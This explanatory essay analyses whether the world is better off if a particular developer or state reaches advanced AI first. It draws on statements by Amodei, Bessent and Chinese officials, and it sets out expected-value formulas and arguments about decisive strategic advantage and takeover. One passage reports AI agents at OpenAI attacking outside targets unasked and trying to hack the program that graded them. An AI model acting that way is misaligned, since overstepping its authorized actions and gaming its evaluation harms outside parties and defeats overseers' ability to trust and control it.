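# Whether it is better for particular developers or states to reach advanced AI first

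## The claim and who has made it

Advanced AI is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds skilled people at most intellectual work. Several governments and AI companies hold that the world will be better off if they, rather than a rival, build it first. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, is a recent statement of this view. Most of the essay argues for pacing, or developing AI more slowly than possible so that safety work can keep up. But because of competition from China, Amodei limits how far he thinks American companies should slow down. In the central passage, quoted in Bauschard's critical reply *The Race to What?* (2026), Amodei agrees with the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, that both America and the rest of the world would be in "grave danger" if China took the lead in AI.

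Amodei gives two reasons for this. He expects projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) to run safety risks that American companies are "carefully preventing". Even if nothing went wrong, he thinks those projects would be able to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. The remark about American care is in tension with the rest of the essay, where Amodei describes an incident in which AI agents at OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, attacked outside targets without being asked to. He adds that similar, less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. The military argument depends on the assumption that a lead in AI would bring a military advantage, and on a prediction about what a government would do with it, rather than on anyone's safety record.

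### What the terms mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI at least as capable as competent humans at all or nearly all cognitive tasks. Definitions vary, so the point at which someone counts as having reached AGI first varies too. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines it more strictly, as AI that equals the most competent humans in every cognitive domain and can pursue complex goals on its own over long periods. For other writers, the goal is superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in almost every field.

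Alignment means getting an AI system to act as its developers or users intend. An aligned system can still serve bad intentions, so Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list the misuse of aligned AGI as a catastrophic risk separate from a takeover by misaligned AGI. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. The OpenAI incident fell well short of that. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, as Amodei grants, though the agents also tried to hack the program that graded them. He worries that an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could do catastrophic damage.

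Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces more capable AI, which then does more of that research. Amodei writes that this is starting to happen across the industry and that progress has been drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026. It makes being first matter more, because a developer a few months ahead might use its better AI to extend its lead. Some people expect such a developer to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning one large enough to dominate the world.

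A lead is how far one actor is ahead of another, usually measured in the months the rival needs to match the leader's best model. Bauschard objects that this leaves out most of what matters between states. One country may have the best model while another has more robots, more factories or better cyber defences, and a rival's release in October can erase a lead held in September. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, partly accepts this. It divides the contest into the capability of models, their adoption at home, their distribution abroad and the political stability of each country, and ranks capability first.

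The paper's best example of what a lead means in practice is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected partners in April 2026. The model can find weaknesses in software and chain them together without human help. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built an equivalent model first, the CCP could have used it to break into American infrastructure. The example answers part of Bauschard's objection because it identifies a specific capability and use. It leaves open how long such an advantage would last once defenders had patched their software.

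### Three claims that people run together

"We must win the AI race" can mean at least three things. The outcome claim is that the world goes better if actor A reaches advanced AI first than if actor B does. The action claim is that A should try to be first, or that others should help A. The self-interest claim is that being first is good for A.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make the action claim precise by defining what it means to race to AGI. On their definition, an actor races when its decisions about AI development depend mainly on the goal of getting there faster than others. It therefore prioritizes avoiding rules and voluntary restraints that would slow its own work, and slowing its competitors.

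The two philosophers distinguish between two reasons an actor might race, which most public statements blur. In the self-interested version, the United States (their usual example) should race because winning would serve American security and prosperity. In the moral version, it should race because an American win would be much better for the world as a whole, not just for Americans. Only the moral version needs the outcome claim, which someone might defend by arguing that liberal democracies are much less likely than authoritarian states to abuse overwhelming power.

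Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue against the self-interested version, which they consider the less demanding of the two, and say that the same arguments undermine the moral version. That seems right for harms that would fall on everybody, such as a loss of control. It is less clear for harms that would fall mainly on the country that races, since a sufficiently selfless government might accept them for the sake of the rest of the world.

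Washington and Beijing can both be right that reaching advanced AI first would serve their own interests, but at most one can be right that the world would be better off if it got there before the other. Evidence that a government badly wants to win, or has good national reasons to, is therefore not evidence that its winning would be better for the world.

The outcome claim doesn't establish the action claim either. Even if the world would be better off with the United States getting there first, an American rush might lead American companies to skip safety tests or persuade China to hurry, and the result could be worse than a slower contest with a less certain winner. Amodei accepts a version of this. He told ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, that he was still concerned about a race because two evenly matched countries would each have good reason to keep pushing the technology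 forward. He proposes keeping China well behind and using part of the lead to proceed more cautiously. Bauschard reads the September essay as saying that the democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead.

### States

*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a history by the AI policy publication Transformer, dates American fear of losing such a race to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. The fear turned into policy under President Biden, whose administration restricted China's access to advanced chips. Officials had come to believe that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever had it first would gain lasting dominance.

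The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, went furthest. Its 2024 report, as quoted by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, which is an explicit statement of the action claim. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title and calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". That sentence does not define winning, whereas the commission named AGI as the goal.

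Bessent made the remarks that Amodei endorsed on 8 September 2026, at an event in Washington. "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," he said, according to The Straits Times' *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*. He added that if China pulled away, nothing else would matter, including the large American defence budget. The report suggests that he had in mind Americans who object to data centres near their homes. NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* also quotes him as concluding, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause." By themselves, these remarks concern American survival, but Amodei broadened them when he spoke of danger to the world.

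On 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay appeared, President Trump was asked whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. He answered that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026) adds that he expected winning to help address the technology's risks. The slogan concerns the winner's interest and holds for any winner, so it gives people outside the United States no reason to prefer an American one.

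### Developers

The companies more often appeal to the interests of the whole world. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Amodei have both said that a more democratic world depends on democratic countries developing AGI before authoritarian ones. OpenAI has also applied the argument to a narrower issue, warning that rules on copyrighted material would hurt America's chances in the race.

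Anthropic has made the case at the greatest length. After the Paris AI summit of February 2025, it wanted "the need for democracies to keep the lead" to be a central topic of the next summit. Its May 2026 paper makes a nearly pure outcome claim, that whether the transition to advanced AI goes well "depends in part on where the most capable systems are built first". Anthropic cautions that the word "race", which the paper uses several times, can wrongly suggest a finish line after which one side has won for good. The company wants the United States and its allies to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, and proposes to achieve this through tighter controls on chip exports and action against distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a stronger one. These measures would also hold back Chinese companies that compete with Anthropic for customers.

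Transformer documents such interests across the industry. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. Alexandr Wang, then the head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement in January 2025 telling Trump that America must win "the AI war"; his company had received a $249 million defence contract in 2022. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that "the free world's very survival" was at stake, and soon afterwards started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. Transformer discloses that its own main funder paid for some of the policy work it describes. None of this shows that the claim is false, but a company's sincerity, even when nobody doubts it, is poor evidence for a conclusion the company profits from.

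Developers also make the claim about each other, usually less openly. Amodei describes Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which a careful company's commercial success forces its competitors to match its safety. This requires Anthropic to be near the front, but not necessarily first. Yet the heads of these companies have also warned about companies like theirs. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) highlights Amodei's statement in January 2026 that after authoritarian governments, "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves". According to Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026), Altman's two main fears are loss of control and too much power in the hands of one person or company. Neither man can consistently claim that a win for his own company would be safe merely because the company is American.

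### China's response

The Chinese government rejects the framing. Two days after Amodei's essay appeared, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fearmongering, confrontation and ruthless rivalry would only disrupt the global governance of AI, which was in nobody's interest. The Polish broadcaster TVN24 reports this in *Chiny wbrew trendowi*, and adds that the state newspaper Global Times read the essay as a veiled call to contain China. A few days earlier, the ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning had responded to an accusation by US agencies that Chinese companies were extracting the abilities of American models. The Vietnamese news site Soha reports in *Mỹ 'sẽ không còn tương lai' nếu thua Trung Quốc* that the ministry called both countries AI powers that should cooperate more, and that Mao attributed China's progress to its own technological strength.

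Neither official claimed that the world would be better off with China in front. But the 2017 plan does aim for world leadership, and Victor Gao, vice-president of a Chinese think tank, has given a defensive reason for this. He told a conference in Malaysia that China "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance" and was therefore committed to AI leadership. NDTV Profit quotes him alongside Bessent. Gao does not speak for the government, but his argument, like the American one, cites the other country's ambition as the reason to seek leadership.

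### Who is at the frontier in December 2026

Three American companies make the strongest models on public sale. In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Google released Gemini 4 Neon within ten days of each other, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a list compiled from the companies' own announcements. Which company leads depends on the test. Fable 5.2 leads the index of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis when it runs at maximum effort. One setting lower, the top models tie at 62, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on their own benchmark of 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, biology and finance, but found it bad at software engineering.

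In an investor's newsletter, *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, Parekh (2026) calls the frontier a two-horse race and leaves out Google. Parekh also writes that insiders at Anthropic and OpenAI fear what their own unreleased models can do. Public rankings do not cover those models, so the companies' order may be different when they are counted.

No Chinese model tops either benchmark, although Alibaba released a new flagship, Qwen4-Max, in the same two weeks. Accounts differ on how far behind the Chinese companies are. In May Anthropic said the best American systems were at least several months ahead, but that such estimates were uncertain. In September The Straits Times said Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were nearly as powerful as American ones at a fraction of the cost.

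## What a direct justification has to establish

Estimates of how far behind China is differ partly because people mean different things by being behind. The claim that the world would be better off with A ahead of B is vague in other ways too. Bauschard uses Amodei's sentence about a Chinese lead as an example. He agrees that the United States can't simply stop developing AI while China continues, but he calls Amodei's argument an "incomplete link chain", a debating term for reasoning that leaves out steps between a cause and the eventual harm. Apart from mentioning drones, Amodei does not explain what China would lead in, by how much, or how a better model would become military power.

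### Restating the claim

Testing the claim that it is better for a particular developer or state to reach advanced AI first requires knowing which actor the claim favours and over which rivals, what that actor would be first to reach, and how long its lead would be. It also requires knowing who would be better off, and compared with what alternative.

"The United States" can mean the federal government or any of the leading American AI companies. Amodei means the companies when he writes about safety and the governments when he writes about military power. It matters just as much who the rival is. *Labs should be explicit about why they are building AGI*, a 2023 forum post, lists wanting to build AGI before a less careful laboratory and worrying about competition from China as separate reasons. These reasons also need separate evidence, because showing that Anthropic is more careful than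 OpenAI would not show whether either company should beat Alibaba.

The hardest part of a direct justification is specifying what a developer or state should be first to achieve. Bauschard lists twelve things a country could lead in, from benchmark scores and cyber defence to technical education. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* counts five separate races between the United States and China, and judges the American position much weaker in the other four than in the race for AGI. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that there is no finish line. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan compares the contest to the space race, but Arbel and Tokson see no equivalent in AI to the Moon landing that ended that race. They argue that a lasting military victory would require the winner to conquer its rival, destroy the rival's ability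 to do AI research, or threaten it with annihilation. If officials have any of these in mind, they should tell the public.

This objection is good against the slogan but weaker against the outcome claim, because one can always name a capability and ask who should have it first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum name a decisive strategic advantage as the goal. They point out that nobody speaks of a GDP race, since economic growth has no point at which someone has won.

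On the size and length of a lead, Bauschard asks whether the advantage works outside a benchmark, whether it defeats the other side's countermeasures, whether its owner can deploy it at scale, and whether it survives the next model release. His example of an advantage that would pass is a Chinese system that could attack American weapons and infrastructure in ways that American systems couldn't detect, counter or recover from. The example is alarming because it describes something one country could do to the other.

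Many American statements about who benefits consider only Americans. Vice President Vance, quoted by Arbel and Tokson, worried that a pause for safety might leave "us all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." To support the outcome claim, he would also have to consider the effects on people in other countries, including China.

A direct justification has to specify the alternative, which is the detail people most often leave out. Amodei writes that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers", and that building it too fast is reckless. This is an argument against one side stopping alone. It doesn't establish whether an American lead is better than an agreement under which both sides slow down, although Amodei proposes attempting such an agreement as the last of his three steps.

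A testable version of his claim might be this: Suppose an American company is at least a year ahead of every Chinese one in building AI that can carry out major cyberattacks without human help. People everywhere will then be better off over the next few decades than if a Chinese company had the same lead, or if both governments had agreed to delay such systems. Amodei hasn't committed to any of these details, and he might prefer others.

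*Labs should be explicit about why they are building AGI* similarly asks companies to state which circumstances justify building something they consider dangerous, and which observations would make them stop. A commenter on the post replied that a company admitting to a 10% chance of killing more than a billion people would lose customers to a competitor that kept quiet. So a company that stays silent may still have such reasons, but outsiders can't check them.

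### Direct and indirect justifications

A direct justification gives reasons to think that the world goes better if A is first. For example, A might be less likely to lose control of its AI, or might do better things with the power. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes one such argument, the "Race-to-Safe-First Thesis", which holds that democracies must reach AGI first so that they can build in good values before authoritarian governments set harmful precedents. Anthropic's paper on competition with China makes the related argument that the leading countries can shape the rules and norms for AI. Both arguments depend on a claim about how being first helps, which critics can dispute. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* replies that a country that reaches AGI first without strong safeguards will immediately lose control of the technology as it spreads, because other governments can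 acquire and modify what they didn't develop.

Several popular arguments are indirect. They may be true, and they may matter, but they don't show that A's being first is better.

One argument for joining the race to AGI is that someone will build it anyway. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) contains a typical version. It argues that several very well-funded actors with bad or indifferent goals are pursuing AGI and will probably continue, so actors with better intentions should "not hold back too much", if only to provide a counterbalance. If true, this rules out the option of nobody building AGI. It doesn't establish whether the people making the argument have better intentions, whether one more contender makes things safer, or whether the others would move just as fast without that contender.

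There is some evidence about what the others intend. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, opposed a moratorium on superintelligence by citing Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, who had announced a plan to reach superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. That is evidence about only one company, and Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China as a country does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

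Another indirect argument is that a careful company has to be at the frontier to influence the rest. Amodei's "race to the top" is the best-known version, and it depends on other companies copying Anthropic's precautions more than its speed. A research version, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report, is that safety researchers need the strongest models, both to study and to use as assistants. Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023 because researchers could learn so little about alignment from the models of the time, which he compares to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine". This is a good reason for safety researchers to have access to strong models, but they would also have it at a company in second or third place. And if they still have so much to learn from today's models, they can wait longer for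 the next ones, which is part of Amodei's own case for slowing down.

The remaining argument is that the other side is bad. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which wrote that China sees AI as a means of "authoritarian population control, full stop". Even if that is right, it doesn't show how A would behave, or how much extra danger is worth accepting to keep the rival from winning. A worse rival can also be a stronger reason not to start a race because, as Rendall and colleagues stress, at most one side can win and nothing guarantees that it will be the United States.

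### A formula for the value of being first

Some simple algebra makes it easier to see how these arguments fit together. Let V_A be the expected value for the world if A is first. Let m_A be the chance that people then lose control of the AI, and u_A the value of the outcome if A keeps control. If loss of control has the value 0, then

V_A = (1 − m_A)u_A

and V_B has the same form. The outcome claim is that V_A is greater than V_B. It can be true because A is safer (m_A is lower), because A would use its power better (u_A is higher), or both. Amodei claims both.

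Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, has a similar formula for the safety half. An actor who believes that its rival is less careful sees an additional benefit in getting there first, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". It equals D(π_self − π_rival), where D is the damage from a catastrophe and π is the chance that the AI is safe. Since π is 1 − m, the premium is the difference in the chance of losing control, multiplied by the damage. But it depends on what the actor believes about its rival, so two rivals can both calculate a positive premium although at most one of them is safer. Tan finds this reasoning in statements by Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk, who run competing companies.

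The action claim needs more. Let p be the chance that A is first if it doesn't race, with B first otherwise. The expected value is then pV_A + (1 − p)V_B. Racing can alter A's chances and also how good either side's win would be. With primes marking the values under racing, the expected value changes by

(p′ − p)(V_A − V_B) + p′(V_A′ − V_A) + (1 − p′)(V_B′ − V_B)

The term with p′ − p is the gain from making the better winner more likely. The other terms are the changes in the value of a win by A and a win by B, each weighted by the probability of that win under racing. If racing makes AI more dangerous, both changes are negative.

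Arbel and Tokson quote Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Supporting that claim requires weighing all the risks of moving too slowly against all the risks of imperfect alignment, so it isn't enough to show that an American win would be better than a Chinese one.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are assumed, not measured. An outcome where A wins and keeps control is worth 0.9, and one where B does is worth 0.5. Whichever side wins has a 20% chance of losing control. Without racing, A has a 60% chance of being first. Racing raises that to 80% but also raises the chance of losing control to 30%, whoever wins.

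| | Without racing | With racing |
|---|---|---|
| A's chance of being first | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Chance of loss of control | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Value if A is first | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Value if B is first | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Expected value | 0.592 | 0.574 |

A is clearly the better winner in both columns, so the outcome claim holds. But if A races, its better odds of winning add 0.064, while the extra danger subtracts 0.072 in the cases where A wins and 0.010 in the cases where B wins. Racing therefore leaves the world worse off by 0.018, so the action claim fails.

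Racing gives an average value of 0.82 when the winner keeps control (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5). Multiplied by the chance of keeping control, this exceeds 0.592, the expected value of not racing, only if the chance of losing control is below about 0.278. Racing is therefore better only if it raises that chance by less than about 0.078.

The result depends heavily on how bad the rival is. If B's win is worth 0.4 instead of 0.5, racing and not racing are equally good, and below 0.4 racing is better. But even if B's win were worth nothing, making it as bad as losing control, racing would stop being the better choice once it raised the chance of loss of control from 20% to 40%.

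Getting AGI sooner may also be valuable whoever wins. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention the argument that if aligned AGI would cure diseases and make people richer, it is better to have it sooner. In the example, racing would be as good as not racing if earlier arrival made a win by either side about 3% more valuable.

How much racing adds to the danger depends partly on how quickly safety research reduces it. Tan assumes that the chance of a safe AGI is 1 − e^(−λτ), where τ is the time spent on safety research and λ is the rate of learning, so the chance rises quickly at first and then more slowly. On that assumption, cutting research time by a quarter would raise the chance of losing control from 20% to 30%, and the break-even point would be a cut of about a fifth. The curve is an assumption too, but a loss of research time is easier to picture than a change in m.

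In a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Roussel and colleagues assume a larger difference in danger, with no risk of catastrophe for a state that pauses and a 15% risk for one that races. With those figures and the other numbers from the example, racing lowers the expected value from 0.74 to 0.697. But they take the 15% from surveys of experts on how likely advanced AI is to end in disaster, which is not the same as the risk that racing adds.

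Loss of control, which could mean human extinction, has a value of 0 only because it is the bottom of the scale. How bad it is depends on how far it lies below the other outcomes. In the example, B's win is 0.4 below A's win, and loss of control is 0.5 below B's win, so the second drop is only slightly larger than the first. Roussel and colleagues allow the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence to exceed the whole value of a safe win, because the collapse of civilization could outweigh any strategic gain. If loss of control is worth −1 and everything else stays the same, racing can add only about 3.5 percentage points of danger before it stops being worthwhile, and if loss of control is worth −5, the limit is about one percentage point.

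As long as both sides are equally likely to lose control, A remains the better winner, because V_A − V_B stays at 0.32 however bad loss of control would be. Someone who is sure that A should win, and then comes to think that loss of control would be far worse than they had supposed, therefore has a strong reason to change their mind about racing but no reason to change their mind about who should win.

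### The conditions to test

A full justification for A's trying to be first has to establish six things.

1. Being first matters. If a lead soon disappears or brings little power, the world ends up in much the same place whoever wins, and V_A − V_B shrinks towards zero. Arbel and Tokson think an American lead is worth having, but no more so than a lead in any other globally competitive industry.

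2. A is the better winner. It has to be safer than its actual rival or likely to use its power better, and any advantage on one count has to outweigh a disadvantage on the other.

3. A's power would be acceptable. A win worth 0.2 is better than a win worth 0.1, but that is no reason to welcome it. Some people also object to anyone's holding so much power without the consent of those it affects, however well the holder uses it.

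4. Racing adds little danger. This includes the danger that comes from the rival's response. If B speeds up as well, so that A's chance of being first stays at 60% while the chance of losing control still rises to 30%, the expected value in the example falls to 0.518.

5. A would use its lead well. Racing could even make A's win safer if A spent the time it gained on safety work. If A used its lead to bring its own chance of losing control down to 15%, while B's rose to 30%, the expected value would be 0.682 and racing would pay easily.

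6. No available alternative is better. Suppose an agreement to slow down left A's odds at 60% and halved the chance of losing control to 10%. Its expected value would be 0.666, slightly more than the 0.656 from a race that added no danger at all.

The outcome claim requires only the conditions about being first and being the better winner. The action claim also requires the others, and they are matters of degree. A very bad rival justifies accepting somewhat more danger, and a lead that A uses well can make up for some of the danger A accepted to get it.

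Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum identify four assumptions behind the self-interested case for racing: AGI is feasible soon, an actor that controls it while its competitors do not gains a decisive strategic advantage, a nation's security and prosperity depend crucially on who gets that advantage, and some other actor is racing or is likely to. None of these concerns the danger that racing adds or what the winner does with its lead. They accept all four for part of their argument and still reject racing, which is consistent because racing could be the wrong choice even if all four assumptions are true.

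### What the formula leaves out

Rendall and colleagues name three dangers of racing: the rival may win, the race may start a war, and people may lose control of the AI. They call any analysis that ignores loss of control "drastically incomplete". The formula covers loss of control and the rival's victory, but it leaves out the possibility that a war could end the race before anyone reaches advanced AI. If a war were as bad as loss of control, racing would no longer be worthwhile once it added about a 10% chance of war, even if it left the chance of losing control at 20%.

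The formula also treats loss of control as a risk only at the moment the winner reaches AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that the first AGI might be safe enough and a later, more powerful system might not be. A low m_A at the start could then understate the overall risk, especially if the competition continues.

There are also only two contenders. Roussel and colleagues make the same simplification and defend it by pointing to the concentration of computing infrastructure and talent. The simplification is more reasonable for states than for companies, since three American companies are close together at the frontier. People in the rest of the world appear only as part of u_A and u_B, where a large gain for some can hide a loss for others. Kumari raises the possibility that countries outside the US–China contest will lose influence over the rules for AI. Someone in India might reasonably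 prefer a somewhat worse outcome in which India had a say.

Rights cause a similar problem. In the formula, enough benefit can outweigh almost anything, including risks a company imposes on people who never agreed to them. Amodei himself writes that society must have a say in how people use this technology. One could lower u_A to reflect a lack of consent, but that wouldn't capture the common view that consent limits what anyone may do in pursuit of a good outcome.

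Finally, nobody knows the probabilities. Tan cites economists who argue that ordinary expected-utility calculations fail under deep uncertainty about catastrophes, and that strong precautions are then justified. Surveys of more than 2,700 AI researchers, cited by Roussel and colleagues, suggest how deep the uncertainty is. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster such as a permanent loss of control, and the rest saw less. A disagreement that large could easily exceed the 7.8 percentage points that decide the answer in the example. Anyone who claims to have calculated that racing is worth it, or that it isn't, should therefore show that the answer holds under very different guesses about m.

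## Whether being first brings lasting power

People who think being first matters enormously usually expect the winner to gain a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) for technological and other advantages large enough to allow "complete world domination".

The forum post *Counter considerations on AI arms races* breaks the American case for racing into its premises. The first is that someone could build an AI that would give one of today's superpowers a major advantage. A sufficiently advanced AI may well do that. But the case for racing also depends on the advantage going to whoever gets there first, even with a rival close behind, and on the advantage lasting.

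### How a small lead could become dominance

The argument begins with recursive self-improvement, which lets the developer with the best AI improve it faster than anyone else, so a small lead widens. The wider lead speeds up science and production in general, which gives the leader better weapons and more of them. Finally, the leader uses its superiority to stop anyone from catching up.

Bostrom thinks much depends on how fast AI progresses. In the historical cases he examines, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next, according to Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a summary of his chapter on the subject. A lead of that size is decisive only if progress is so fast that a project a few months behind is far weaker.

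When AI speeds up AI research, a small lead can briefly become a large advantage. In an invented example, two projects go through the same steps, one two months behind the other. The first step takes eight months, and each later step takes half as long as the one before. After 14 months the leader has finished three steps and the follower two. Less than two months later the leader has finished six, and the follower still only two. But the follower is still just two months behind, so it finishes its sixth step two months after the leader does. To gain lasting power, the leader has to use its short period of superiority to stop the follower.

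If each step in AI development is harder than the last, the leader's advantage shrinks. Suppose the steps take 2, 4, 8 and 16 months. When the leader finishes the fourth, a follower two months behind has only an eighth of that step left.

Leopold Aschenbrenner expects AI to speed up technological progress, and expects the leader to be able to turn this into a military advantage. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he imagines billions of automated scientists compressing a century of military progress into less than a decade. He draws a comparison with the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition defeated the world's fourth-largest army in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 31 tanks and the Iraqis more than 3,000, although the two sides were about equal in numbers. Aschenbrenner attributes the victory to a technological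 lead of 20 to 30 years. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if AI improves itself very rapidly.

Anthropic argues that a developer with more computer chips can run more experiments and so find better algorithms. As models do more of the research themselves, the company expects this feedback loop to strengthen until an advantage in computing power becomes "a durable lead in AI itself". It cites an analysis predicting that Huawei's chips will provide 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also expects a lead in AI to spread to semiconductors, biotechnology and new materials as AI speeds up research in those fields. Anthropic does not say that this widening advantage would end in world domination.

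According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), such a lead would become permanent only if AI went through a "phase change", after which the leader could maintain and consolidate its advantage indefinitely. It is hard to rule out such a change, and also hard to say what anyone would observe shortly before it happened.

### Evidence that research is speeding up

By late 2026 there was some evidence on whether AI research was accelerating in this way. Amodei said that progress had been drastically faster since the summer. His statement carries some weight because he sees models before their release, but outsiders can't check it because they don't. Rendall and colleagues write more cautiously that the early stages of an intelligence explosion are "arguably" visible, given how much AI engineering now depends on coding agents.

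Anthropic reports that with access to Claude Mythos Preview, the makers of Firefox fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in one month as in an average month of 2025. Fixing bugs is a single task related to AI research, but a whole research project also has parts that AI may not speed up, such as waiting for a training run to finish. If AI does 80% of the work 20 times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the project goes about four times faster, and even infinitely fast AI could not make it more than five times faster.

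Sceptics also expect each advance to be harder than the last. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Brundage and Werner on the diminishing returns from adding computing power and data, which make it harder to advance the frontier than to catch up with it. AI might get around this by finding more efficient ways to train its successors, but those gains could diminish too. Rendall and colleagues name the philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* as perhaps one of the two strongest sceptical pieces. But more than half of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. AI may not have reached that stage, so the forecast doesn't show whether the acceleration has begun.

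Even clear evidence that AI speeds up research would not show that the leader was pulling away, since the follower can use AI for research too. According to a 2026 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, an American national security publication, the American lead over China has shrunk from more than a year to two or three months. Anthropic blames smuggled chips and copied models, and may be right that the lead would grow without them. But if the piece's figures are roughly correct, the follower's ways of catching up have so far outweighed the leader's compounding gains from using AI for research.

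### Theft and copying

A state that steals a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, can run the model without training it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that experts generally put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where the top level would withstand a priority operation by a well-resourced state. Reaching level four or five would take more than a few months of quick fixes. A rival can also sabotage or attack the leader's data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that a huge lead would be difficult to build while rivals have these options, though they allow that AI might eventually improve defences enough to remove some of them.

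Aschenbrenner also warned in 2024 that China could easily infiltrate American laboratories and, by stealing an automated AI researcher, start its own intelligence explosion. If it were then less cautious than the United States, it might reach superintelligence first. He concludes that the laboratories should lock down their secrets. Until they do, his argument gives the American government little reason to expect that America would stay ahead if its companies reached advanced AI first.

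Bostrom apparently thought that even a rival who watched the leader closely would need months to change its own approach. A commenter on Grace's summary replies that a government with access to the code could run it. That is true of a single copy, but the number of copies a government can run depends on how many chips it has, so the American advantage in chips would still matter after a theft.

Being first may bring little lasting power. In Anthropic's bad scenario for 2028, Chinese models are only a few months behind and China puts them to use more quickly, so the democracies have no security advantage from AI "despite having developed the technology first".

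A company would find it harder than a state to turn a lead into dominance. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, in a guest contribution to Grace's summary, points out that small groups usually sell or lease a new technology, after which it spreads. He calculated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Budgets have grown since 2014, and by the same calculation a company that spends $100 billion would need only a hundredfold increase. But Christiano thought a company with that much economic power would be more likely to have its assets seized by a government than to take over the world. Whether a particular developer keeps the benefits of being first may therefore depend on its government.

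### From better AI to military power

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that there is a threshold, often imagined by supporters of racing, beyond which AI gives its owner dominance over everyone with weaker AI. AI at capability level 30 might be able to defeat AI at level 15 but not AI at level 29. The leader may need to be many levels ahead to dominate, which is possible only if progress is very fast or the rival stops advancing.

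Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argues that a decisive advantage does not require a sudden jump. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) argues this by analogy with historical examples, and he describes it as one argument among many. In a comment on Grace's summary, he defends the example of the Spanish, who conquered empires of millions in the Americas with a few hundred men. Other readers object that the conquests owed much to European diseases and large numbers of local allies. Kokotajlo replies that an AI taking over the world would find allies too. The example supports the idea that a modest technological advantage can be decisive when the other side is divided and unprepared, but those conditions would not hold between China and the United States.

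Military power also depends on production, since a better drone design is useless until someone builds the drones in large numbers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Ding and Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and think states are unlikely to turn AI advances into military dominance quickly. Slow progress in robotics is another reason for doubt. Aschenbrenner, however, expects AI to solve robotics and fill the leading country with robot factories. Even if he is right, a rival can try to catch up while the leader builds them.

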